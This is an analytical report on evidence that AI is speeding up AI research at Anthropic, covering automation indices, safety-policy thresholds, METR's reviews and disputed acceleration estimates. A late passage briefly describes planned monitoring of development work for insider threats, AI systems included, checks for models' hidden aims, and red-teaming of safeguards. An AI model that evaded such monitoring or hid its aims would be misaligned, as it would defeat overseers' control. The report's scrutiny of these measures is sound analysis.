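The follow-up therefore makes it less likely that Anthropic's staff are imagining their gains, but it does not show how large the gains are. METR has also surveyed a wide range of engineers and researchers, who reported an average uplift of around 2, according to Kwa. Anthropic's researchers had earlier access to a stronger model, so a higher figure is plausible. They may also share a culture of high expectations for AI.

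METR (2026) thought an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff provided little evidence about overall risk because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing, and the known difficulty of getting calibrated answers. A poll of 130 people largely addresses the sample size problem. Poor calibration is harder to fix, because a larger sample doesn't correct an error that most respondents share.

### The automation index

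Anthropic's September index is based on records of work instead of staff estimates. The company's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the index as one of three measurements for the public, along with figures on oversight of AI agents and allocation of computing power.

The index uses a scale from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). O\*NET is a database that describes about 1,000 American jobs by the tasks they involve. Its entry for computer researchers is too vague for tracking automation, so Epoch AI made its own list of more than sixty tasks in AI research and rated each from 0 to 5.

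| Level | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Nothing useful | Everything |
| AL1 | Occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing | Work as they did before |
| AL2 | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Do most of the work and review everything |
| AL3 | Does large chunks under close direction | Make the decisions and put the pieces together |
| AL4 | Completes most of the task from a high-level request | Supervise, correct and approve |
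| AL5 | Does the whole task | Little or nothing |

Epoch AI calls its ratings "quite subjective" and the task list a first attempt. It also points out that future AI systems might not need to do some of the tasks, such as writing memos for colleagues, and might make progress in ways that look nothing like human research.

Anthropic reviewed its internal work records, including Slack messages, and had its own models rate how far AI had automated the work. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude was at AL4 for 26% of the company's AI research in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. It also reports that more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above and that none of the areas Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

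The 90% includes the 26%, so roughly two-thirds of the work was at AL3, where a person still directs Claude closely. Some reports were unclear about the overlap. Ghaffary wrote in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Claude "also" collaborates with staff on about 90% of their work, which could suggest that the two figures are separate.

Work records are a better source than memory, but they leave things out. A researcher may post that Claude fixed a bug and not mention the hour spent correcting its first two attempts, which would make the index too high. Claude may also finish routine jobs that nobody discusses, which would make the index too low. Decisions that people reach in conversation may leave no record, and these probably include some of the choices about research direction that AI is worst at making.

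The result also depends on whether the ratings are weighted equally or by hours of work. If a team completes 90 one-hour tasks led by Claude and ten 30-hour tasks led by people, Claude leads 90% of the tasks but only 23% of the hours. Neither weighting reflects importance, since one of the long tasks might determine what the company trains next.

Like OpenAI's classifier, a model that rates its own kind of work might overlook the working model's mistakes, which would make the index too high. It might also mistake routine human approval for close direction and rate AL4 work as AL3, which would make the index too low. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work.

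The February figure limits this risk somewhat. If the same model rated both months under the same instructions, it does not routinely rate work that people plainly led as AL4, because it gave that rating to less than 1% of the work in February. Any serious exaggeration would have to come from borderline cases between AL3 and AL4, which may have become much more common by August. If Anthropic changed the rating model or its instructions between the two months, part of the rise could come from more lenient rating.

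### The index as a threshold

The scale suggests two thresholds, which are Claude leading half of the company's AI research and some of the work reaching AL5. According to Mint, Claude would reach AL5 if it could identify a problem, work out what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and deploy it without human involvement. How much this would matter depends on the task. An agent that notices a failed job, repairs the settings and restarts it might reach AL5 long before one that designs a new training method.

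Outside observers would learn more about the company as a whole if the index reached a half, but not much about its pace, because the same index value can go with different speeds. Suppose the index weights work by the time it would take people without AI, and AL4 work now takes them a tenth of that time. If AI saved no time on the other 74%, the company's researchers would work 1.3 times as fast as they would without AI. If it halved the time for the roughly 64% at AL3 and saved none on the rest, they would work 2.2 times as fast.

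The speed at which the index rises is also a poor guide to how fast automation is advancing. Suppose the degree of automation across pieces of work follows a bell curve, and the whole curve shifts upwards at a constant rate. If 1% of the work was above the AL4 line in February and 26% in August, the same steady shift would put about 85% above it by the next February and more than 99% six months later. The index would rise sharply and then level off, even though automation was advancing at a constant rate.

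A company can also change the index without changing its models, because the index measures how the models are used. Anthropic expects its numbers to shift if AI companies agree to slow down. It could also lower them on its own by restricting what Claude may do, even as Claude became more capable. If a regulator tied new duties to the 50% mark, a company would have a reason to stay below it by adding occasional human sign-offs or breaking large requests into smaller ones.

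That freedom also makes companies hard to compare. One company might record "repair the training pipeline" as a single task that its AI led, while another might record the same work as ten small tasks that an engineer assigned one at a time, which looks more like AL3. Anthropic wants other developers to publish similar measurements, but according to Business Today it accepts that there is no standard method.

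Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures can't be compared directly. OpenAI used Epoch AI's categories of research to sort its agents' tokens, while Anthropic used Epoch AI's scale to rate who led the work. Their success rates aren't comparable either. In May 2026, Claude Code succeeded without correction in 76% of Anthropic's most open-ended sessions, as judged by another Claude. OpenAI's agents had a 35% success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October. Anthropic sorted sessions by difficulty and OpenAI sorted tasks by length, so the gap is almost no evidence of which company's agents are better.

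An auditor could check Anthropic's 26% with fairly modest effort. They would draw their own random sample of work from the same period, rate it without seeing Claude's ratings, and ask the staff involved what is missing from the records. With 200 pieces of work, a true share of 26% would usually give a result between 20% and 32%, which is precise enough to rule out 5% or 50%. To check whether the trend is real, the auditor would also need to rate a sample from February by the same rules. A second auditor should rate some of the same items, because the line between AL3 and AL4 is a matter of judgement.

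Outsiders would struggle to check these figures because they would need access to private messages, unreleased research and busy staff. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams, and to have them monitor metrics such as these. The evaluators might still be unable to show the public the evidence for their conclusions. When METR assessed the company's research in the autumn of 2026, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

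## Thresholds in safety policies and METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each written thresholds for AI research into a safety policy, a published document that lists the capabilities a company considers dangerous and how it plans to handle them. Unlike a change in an automation index, crossing one of these thresholds should change what the company does. That gives the company a reason to delay declaring a crossing, and all three companies decide for themselves whether they have crossed a threshold.

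### The three companies' thresholds

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy as version 3.0 in February 2026 and had reached version 3.3 by 26 May. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) sets out two ways to meet the policy's threshold for AI research. The first is a model that could replace the company's entire research staff, including engineers, at a competitive cost. The second is a doubling of the pace of progress, so that AI capabilities improve as much in one year as they would in two at the baseline rate. A doubling counts only if automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it and the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues. Anthropic can declare the threshold met if it observes or expects such a doubling.

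The baseline has changed. In 2025 it was the average growth in the effective compute of the world's most capable model between early 2018 and early 2024. Anthropic estimated this at roughly 35-fold a year, so two years' growth in one year would have been about a thousandfold increase. Version 3.0 described the threshold more loosely, as compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean either faster progress or more productive researchers, and in April Anthropic clarified that it meant progress. That threshold is much harder to reach, because doubling the pace of progress would take about a 3.5-fold uplift in researcher productivity, by the rough formula Kwa cites.

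Anthropic now compares the pace with the progress it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. This suits the purpose better than a comparison with a fixed period, because it tries to isolate AI's contribution. But nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have moved in 2026 without Claude, whereas outsiders could at least try to estimate the growth in effective compute from 2018 to 2024.

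OpenAI's thresholds come from version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025. A model reaches the High level if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches the Critical level if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it brings about a generational improvement in models in a fifth of the time that took in 2024 and keeps this up for several months. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was rewriting the framework, so this wording may have changed. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), posted the same day, gives rapid progress in the company's internal research as one reason for strengthening its safeguards, along with the Hugging Face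 incident and Astra's possible cyber capabilities.

The September 2025 edition of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also has two levels for AI research. A model reaches the automation level if it could do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. It reaches the acceleration level if its use has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates. The February 2025 edition gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example.

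| | Anthropic | OpenAI (version 2) | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace | Twice the baseline | Critical: five times the baseline, for several months | Substantially above historical rates |
| Capability | Could replace all research staff | High: a mid-career engineer for every researcher. Critical: a superhuman research scientist | Could replace any AI research team |
| Baseline for pace | Progress without significant help from AI | 2024 | Historical rates |
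| Who decides | The company | Its leaders, advised by an internal safety group | The company, through internal councils |
| What follows | Planned security, monitoring and alignment work | High: security controls. Critical: a halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards | Tighter security and a safety review before launch or large-scale internal use |
| Could outsiders check? | Only with internal data and forecasts | High: by polling staff. Critical pace: partly, from released models | Only with internal data |

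Two companies could make identical progress and reach opposite verdicts. If Anthropic and OpenAI were both improving their models at three times the baseline rate, Anthropic would have crossed its twofold threshold, while OpenAI would still be well short of the fivefold pace in its Critical threshold.

OpenAI's pace threshold is the easier one for an outsider to rule out. If the best models gained about 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index in 2024, a fivefold pace would be about 75 points a year. OpenAI's own figure since August 2025 is 16.4 points a year. A company could hide some progress by withholding models, but its released models would have to lag very far behind its internal ones to hide a difference that large for long.

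In the November poll described earlier, 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers preferred the latest internal model to a mid-career human engineer and a 2024 model. That comparison is nearly the same as the criterion for the High level. Taken at face value, the answers put the model above the High threshold, although the sample is small and the criterion covers every researcher at the company. An outside evaluator could repeat the poll with a random sample of staff in an afternoon.

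Outsiders have little more than Google DeepMind's own conclusion about whether a model has reached each level. According to FutureSearch, a forecasting company, the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, announced at the end of September 2026, lists both levels as not reached. FutureSearch puts the chance that Google DeepMind reports a crossing before the end of 2027 at about 31%.

Crossing a threshold also binds a company to less than the word "policy" suggests. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on version 2, notes that OpenAI had not yet specified its responses to Critical capabilities. Anthropic separates what it plans to do itself from stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following the stricter ones alone. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that senior executives, the board and the Long-Term Benefit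 Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, can each veto big advances in capability, but reads the policy as a plan of action rather than a set of commitments because Anthropic can change it at any time.

### The February report and METR's first review

Before the February rewrite, Anthropic's policy had a separate threshold for the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold, but conceded that confidently ruling it out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than the company would like.

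Two weeks later, version 3.0 introduced Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every few months to assess the danger from all its models together. In the first, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed a very low risk of catastrophe from automating research and development in any field. Its evidence included a survey of how staff used Opus 4.6.

METR reviewed this part of the report with access to some non-public material and published its findings on 8 May. It agreed that the risk was very low but thought Anthropic had not shown this. Based on Anthropic's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

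Much of the criticism concerned the survey's size, coarseness and framing. A small survey can't rule out much. In a hypothetical survey where all 16 respondents say a model could not replace a junior researcher, as many as one in six of the whole staff might still think it could. A yes-or-no question also hides how close respondents thought the model was, which is what readers of an early warning most need to know.

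Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". This matters in a small survey, where one person's doubt can be the most interesting result. Anthropic planned to correct the public version, so METR wrote a second review of the expected text. The second review dropped the complaint about the missing answer but kept METR's finding that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

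METR's more important objection was that Anthropic had argued about the wrong level of capability. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not automate all of its research, but a model that falls short of that might still make research much faster. If Opus 4.6 had tripled the pace of progress while every researcher kept their job, Anthropic's argument would still have been correct, but it would not have addressed the danger of faster progress.

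METR still accepted the conclusion because it had evidence that Anthropic had not used, including its own tests of Opus 4.6. The public had also been using the model for about three months without anyone reporting that it had automated research in a key field. The absence of such reports is decent evidence about a released model, because thousands of people would have had reason to publicise such a result. It would not help in assessing a model that only Anthropic's staff could use.

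The review was well reasoned, but it also came late. Outsiders received it in May, and by March Anthropic's researchers were already working with Mythos Preview, a stronger model than the one reviewed.

### "Less than a factor of 2"

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic published its second Risk Report, which covers February to July. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with noticeably less conviction, because its best task-based tests had saturated. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) listed an updated threshold for AI research among the changes since February.

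Once the tests were no longer informative, assessments relied more on trends in the pace of progress, which outsiders could see only in part. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Model 2, which the company had assessed, appeared to be more powerful than Mythos and would not go on sale. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the Long-Term Benefit Trust had been able to request an external review since April but had not done so. METR conducted its second review under an arrangement with Anthropic itself, as part of a larger assessment of acceleration at the company.

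In the public report, Anthropic wrote that leading indicators pointed to acceleration "by less than a factor of 2" and that it did not believe its models had reached the threshold. METR saw a longer, private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. But METR thought those models had plausibly already crossed the threshold, which it describes as an early warning.

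Zinner reports that, by METR's calculation, the figures in the private report imply an acceleration of 1.97. That is less than 2, so Anthropic's sentence was true. But it would also have been true of an acceleration of 1.2, and readers of the public report could not tell which the company had in mind. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR's complaint that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring."

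No one can measure the pace of progress precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's later estimate for Anthropic had a margin of error from about 20% below the central figure to almost 50% above it. If the July figure had a similar margin, the chance that the true acceleration was above 2 would be just under 50%.

The policy counts a doubling only if AI is plausibly behind a substantial part of it. Anthropic was fairly confident that the acceleration in 2025 came from factors other than AI, but it also believed that its models had been a key factor in sustaining the faster trend until July.

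This makes the baseline hard to determine, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose Anthropic's models used to gain 10 points a year on some index, the pace rose to 14 in late 2025 for reasons unrelated to AI, and it reached 19.7 by July. If those other causes would have lasted, Anthropic would have expected 14 points a year without AI, and the acceleration that counts is a factor of 1.4. If they would soon have faded, it would have expected about 10, and the factor is 1.97. The scores are the same in both cases, so even an outsider with every benchmark score in the company would have to judge whether the other causes would have lasted.

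Most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the July models had not crossed the threshold, so the dispute was largely about how to report a result close to it. An early warning is of little use if the company waits until it is sure. On these figures, METR's "plausible" describes the situation better than "less than a factor of 2" does. Readers still have to take the 1.97 on trust because the figures behind it are private, but METR had less reason than Anthropic to overstate or understate it.

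This correction came 12 weeks after the August report, when the models in question were 16 weeks old. If Anthropic was progressing at double its old pace, it made as much progress in those 16 weeks as it would previously have made in more than seven months.

### Estimates in the system cards

Anthropic also estimates its acceleration in the system cards for new models, so outsiders get updates between Risk Reports. thezvi cites an acceleration of at least 1.5 from the card for Claude Opus 5.5, which came out in September 2026, and about 1.7 from the card for Haiku 5.5.

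The Haiku figure appears to be a ratio of slopes. Anthropic scores its models on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and plots the scores against time. One line runs through the scores before a chosen date, here around October 2025, and another runs through the scores after it. The acceleration is the slope of the later line divided by the slope of the earlier one. When METR included recent models that the public cannot use, the ratio rose to about 1.9.

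The calculation is simple, but a short period after the break makes it fragile. Suppose the old pace was 12 points a year and the models then gained 15.3 points in nine months. That is 20.4 points a year, or 1.7 times the old pace. If the last model's score were two points too high, the true ratio would be about 1.5, and if it were two points too low, the ratio would be about 1.9. An ordinary error in one score can therefore account for the whole spread between the published estimates. (This assumes a line through only the first and last scores. A line fitted to many models would move less.)

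An analyst who looks for the sharpest bend in the scores will usually find one, because scores scatter around even a steady trend. A break chosen in advance, such as the date when most staff got access to a new coding agent, would be better evidence. It would also provide some evidence about the cause, which a ratio of slopes cannot do by itself.

Anthropic's published figures put the acceleration below 2 in August, at 1.5 or more in September, and then at about 1.7. An outsider who saw only these figures could not have told whether the acceleration had stayed close to 2 throughout or climbed slowly from 1.5. The private figures from July were already at the top of that range.

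Well-informed outsiders had expected less. Ryan Greenblatt, whose formula for turning uplift into pace appeared earlier, had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for 2026, according to thezvi. His forecast covered only AI's effect, whereas a ratio of slopes reflects every cause, so the two are not strictly comparable. Even so, outside experts seem to have learned a good deal from numbers that Anthropic could have published earlier.

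### Anthropic declares the threshold met

On the day METR published its review, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, posted a reply, which is reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, that AI was speeding up the company's research, and that it was hard to say by exactly how much. He promised a report in the coming weeks with Anthropic's own analysis, including where the company stood relative to its policy.

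The answer came five days later in a different document, a revised version of the company's prospectus. Zinner compared the versions.

| Filing | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
| 2 November | It had failed to identify one in time in the past, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 10 November | It had determined that it had met the threshold |

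Anthropic based the determination on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models." In the same version, it deleted a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's newest released model, is dated one day before that filing. In the card, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider Mythos 5.2 to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and that the model did not seem close to replacing the company's research staff. Zinner points out that both documents can be right, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. The policy allows for this by letting Anthropic act on a doubling it expects.

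A company has good reason to act on expectations. Anthropic told investors that much of its evidence comes from lagging indicators. By the time benchmark scores show a faster trend, staff have finished the research behind them and are using the results to build the next model. A company that waited for an unmistakable doubling would cross its own early-warning threshold months before it gave any warning.

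An expectation gives outsiders even less to check than a ratio of slopes. They could in principle recompute the ratio if they had the scores, but to check the expectation they would need the forecast behind it. METR lists forecasts of future models' metrics among the material that Anthropic's redactions kept out of its published assessment. The filing doesn't specify which models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when, so a forecast of 2.1 for next month and one of 4 for next year would both justify the same statement.

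thezvi quotes Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, as also concluding that the threshold had already been crossed, based on her reading of her colleagues' assessment and Anthropic's policy. Her view concerns Anthropic's pace of progress, which METR estimated in October had roughly doubled, with AI probably responsible for most of the increase. It therefore doesn't conflict with the judgement of most of the researchers that the July models fell short.

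The public learned of the crossing from a prospectus, which is odd. One reason to trust the statement is that a company is legally liable for false statements to investors, whereas it would be harder to sue Anthropic over a badly worded Risk Report. But a prospectus also has to warn of anything that might go wrong, which is a reason to declare a threshold met when in doubt. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page by 12 November, and the analysis McCandlish had promised had not yet appeared. Anthropic told investors that it was still assessing the data and the implications, and that further reports would follow.

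Those implications are the reason for having a threshold. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic planned to have made its AI harder to steal, and to be monitoring everything in its AI development, by the time it reached the threshold. The policy calls this monitoring "eyes on everything". Anthropic would record critical development work and use AI to search the records for threats from insiders, including AI systems. It also plans to systematically assess whether its models have hidden or harmful aims.

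If the threshold has been met, this work is due now. Anthropic has not said publicly how much of it is finished, and only staff and invited evaluators could observe most of it. One unusually concrete goal is for Anthropic's own testers to find more ways around its models' safeguards than all the participants in its established bug-bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to report such flaws. Only Anthropic knows what its testers have found, although the bounty participants know their own findings.

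## METR's assessment inside Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR carried out a high-access assessment at Anthropic, based on the company's private data and interviews with its staff. The researchers wanted to know whether Anthropic's progress had accelerated, how much of the acceleration came from AI, and whether a bottleneck would soon limit it. METR published the report on 5 November, together with its review of the August Risk Report. This is the closest outsiders have come to verifying that a company's pace of research has changed.

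### What Anthropic let METR see and publish

Four METR researchers carried out the assessment, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reproduces a list of what they saw. Anthropic gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models, along with sample tasks and forecasts for a future model. It also shared figures on algorithmic efficiency, headcount, code output, spending on AI agents and the computing power used in each area of training. The researchers held about 15 interviews with key staff. The topics were wide-ranging but set in advance, and they excluded the most sensitive ones.

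Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, so it had to rely largely on scores that Anthropic supplied. In a few cases, Anthropic also withheld relevant information as too sensitive. METR worked most closely with two Anthropic employees, who collected data, ran analyses and commented on its work. METR believes nobody at Anthropic knows more about measuring the acceleration than they do, but this also meant that Anthropic's staff helped shape the evidence.

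Anthropic could redact anything not already public. In return, METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. METR submitted about 100 pages and could publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

Mother Jones describes critics who doubt that METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. METR did contradict Anthropic in this case, finding that the company's public Risk Report had understated the acceleration. But depending on companies could still affect how hard METR presses them for data they would rather withhold.

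The results became public a week after METR finished its work. But the faster trend began around October 2025, so outsiders waited about a year for an independent estimate of its size.

### A steeper line since October 2025

METR concluded that, as of October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The estimate is the researchers' overall judgement and draws on evidence they could not publish.

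The main calculation METR could publish uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. As in the company's system cards, acceleration is a ratio of slopes, in this case the slope after October 2025 divided by the slope before it. METR estimates a ratio of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, gives the later slope as about 29 points a year. Dividing by 1.9 puts the earlier slope at about 15. At the old pace, Anthropic would have needed nearly two years to make the gains of the last one.

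The interval extends further above 1.9 than below it, as expected for a ratio with an uncertain denominator. The acceleration would be about 1.5 if the old pace was 19 points a year, and about 2.6 if it was 11. The estimate therefore depends on how accurately the old pace is known, and METR suspects that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

The confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 also leaves out uncertainty about the choice of method. According to Rodriguez, METR repeated the analysis with different statistical methods, benchmarks and sets of models, and almost every version still gave a figure of about two. But Lorica gives the full range as 1.1 to 2.9, and a figure of 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Both 1.1 and 1.4 are below the interval, so the interval alone makes the published scores seem more conclusive than they are.

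### What the unreleased models add

METR's chart includes three recent models that the public cannot use, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Model 2's training run finished in July, Model 3's in August to September, and Model 4's in September to October.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that these models account for the difference between METR's 1.9 and the 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 system card. If both figures start from the same baseline of about 15 points a year, the extra models raised the later slope from about 26 points a year to 29. That change is small compared with the uncertainty in either number.

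The unreleased models matter more for the shape of the trend. On METR's line, Anthropic's models after Claude Mythos Preview gain about 14.5 points every six months, up from about 7.5 before it. An outsider who saw only the released models could argue that scores jumped once, at Mythos Preview, and then kept rising at the old rate. thezvi thinks the unreleased models rule that out.

They don't rule out a jump combined with a smaller change of pace. The philosopher Toby Ord points out that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which would normally bring a one-off gain. Rodriguez reports that when Ord allows for that gain, the remaining acceleration is only about 1.4. dprkay had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos also fits well if the slope afterwards is 1.63 times the earlier slope.

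| Analysis of the index scores | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Released models only, from the Haiku 5.5 system card | About 1.7 |
| Unreleased models added, METR's main estimate | 1.9 |
| Other companies' models included | 1.4 |
| One-off jump at Mythos, Ord | About 1.4 |
| One-off jump at Mythos, dprkay | 1.63 |
| The same, with the faster pace starting ten weeks later | 1.69 |

dprkay's figures use the slope before Mythos as their baseline, which includes some months of the faster period, so they are not strictly comparable with the others. Even so, every analysis in the table shows some acceleration. They disagree about whether it is closer to a half or to a doubling, and a few scores from one model family make most of the difference.

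The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied to Ord that the index was just the main part of METR's reasoning that Anthropic had not redacted, not METR's main reason for its conclusion. METR does report that the redacted evidence made it take the twofold figure more seriously. That is a reasonable answer to someone who trusts METR, but Ord cannot examine the redacted evidence.

### What caused the acceleration

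The obvious alternative to AI as the cause of the steeper line is more computing power, because Anthropic spent far more on it in 2026. Computing power could explain the change only if its growth sped up. It was already growing fast before October 2025, and growth at the same rate would have kept adding about the same number of index points each year.

Suppose training compute had been growing fourfold a year and had supplied half of the old 15 points. For compute alone to double the total, its contribution would have to triple, from 7.5 points to 22.5. Each fourfold increase in compute adds roughly the same number of points to the index, so tripling the contribution would take 64-fold growth a year (4 × 4 × 4).

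METR had the training compute figures and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. The company's prospectus gives this some support, because spending on computing for research and internal use rose only about fivefold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. The support would be weaker if the old growth rate had been only twofold, since eightfold growth would then have been enough to cause the acceleration.

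This finding doesn't fully answer Ord's objection, because a single large run can lift a model above the trend even if compute grows steadily over several years. It also doesn't cover compute used for experiments, which can speed up research without making any final training run larger.

METR also considered a hiring spree, a large store of new data and a research breakthrough as possible causes. According to Rodriguez, these may have set off the acceleration but cannot explain why it has lasted. METR tentatively estimates that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026. It thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, so the 80% does not apply to the whole year.

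In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double the figure they had given for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because staff put little effort into them and because individual productivity differs from the pace of a whole company. If the twelvefold increase were real, Greenblatt's rough formula implies that progress would be almost four times as fast, well above the top of METR's range.

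The interviews gave more detail about how AI helped. One researcher said promising directions had emerged because people could "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". Staff told METR that the acceleration came mainly from this kind of assistance, with a few signs that AI working on its own would soon contribute more.

The 11 researchers quoted in METR's report didn't all agree that AI was the main cause. By dprkay's count, two pointed to hiring. One ranked it first among the causes, and the other put it in the top two. A researcher identified as L favoured another non-AI explanation, which Anthropic redacted.

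The timing of the acceleration is poor evidence that AI caused it. The acceleration seems to begin around when Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. But dprkay expects a fairly long delay between a better tool's arrival and its effect on scores, because researchers have to learn to use it and then train the next model. A tool that arrived in October 2025 should therefore have affected scores some months later. This fits METR's view that other causes mattered more at first.

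In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that goes back to 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation. The industry's best scores began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Almost all of that speed-up came from OpenAI. Anthropic's scores kept rising at their earlier rate until late 2025, when that rate also roughly doubled. If coding agents had caused a second speed-up, one would expect some company's scores to be rising at four times the original rate, but each company's rate seems to have doubled only once. On this view, Anthropic's speed-up came from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which OpenAI had benefited from about a year earlier.

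OpenAI's figures give this reading some support. Its researchers have greatly increased their use of agents, yet its models' index scores have risen barely faster than the industry's trend since August 2025. If agents could double a company's pace, their effect on OpenAI's scores should have been more visible. However, OpenAI restricted work on its best models for part of the summer, and the period includes months in 2025 when agents were much weaker.

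nostalgebraist's explanation would also account for the lower figure when the comparison includes other companies. METR had considered that Anthropic might simply have been catching up, or that its models might have been less tuned to the tests than its rivals' were. A one-time improvement in training should leave the line straight at its new slope, whereas a feedback loop should keep bending it upwards. METR saw evidence that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, which points towards the feedback loop, but the public can't assess how strong that evidence is.

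### Whether AI alone has doubled the pace

Even if all of METR's central estimates are right, AI alone has not doubled Anthropic's pace. If the pace has risen from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80% of the rise, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8, assuming the effects of different causes add together. That assumption would be natural if AI and new staff worked on separate projects.

If the effects multiply, the same 80% applies to the logarithm of the increase. AI then accounts for a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.74, and everything else for a factor of 1.15. This calculation fits when AI also makes the new staff more productive.

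| Total acceleration | AI's part if effects add | AI's part if effects multiply |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.24 | 1.23 |
| 1.4 | 1.32 | 1.31 |
| 1.9 | 1.72 | 1.67 |
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.74 |
| 3 | 2.60 | 2.41 |

If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, the total would have to reach 2.25 times (if effects add) or 2.38 times (if they multiply) for AI alone to double the pace. Both figures are well inside METR's range of 1.3 to 3. The evidence points against AI alone having doubled the pace but doesn't rule it out.

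Anthropic's policy instead requires a doubled pace of progress, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of it. AI's 80% would surely count as substantial, so whether the requirement is met depends on what the new pace is compared with.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra concludes from METR's report that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Her baseline is the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much. On METR's central estimate, the ratio is 2, which is just enough to make her conclusion right.

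The policy also calls for a comparison with the progress Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. On the figures above, other causes alone would have raised the pace to between 1.15 and 1.2 times the old one. The current pace is therefore 1.67 to 1.74 times what it would have been without that help, which is below the threshold.

Another difficulty is that METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, while the policy is about the progress of AI capabilities in general. Someone could accept all of METR's numbers and still hold that nobody has shown the doubling the policy describes. Anthropic avoided these difficulties by declaring the threshold met based on what it expects from future models.

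The policy also counts a doubling only if the trend seems likely to bring greater acceleration. METR found no bottleneck in algorithms, data, training compute or experimental compute that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this finding because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic redacted the analysis, so readers can't tell which bottlenecks looked serious at first or what changed METR's mind.

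### METR's doubts about its own estimate

METR began with reasons to expect no large acceleration. Because of diminishing returns and the dependence on computing power, doubling the overall pace would take a remarkable increase in other inputs. After seeing the evidence, most people on the project came to believe that the pace had roughly doubled, but significant uncertainty and disagreement remained within the team.

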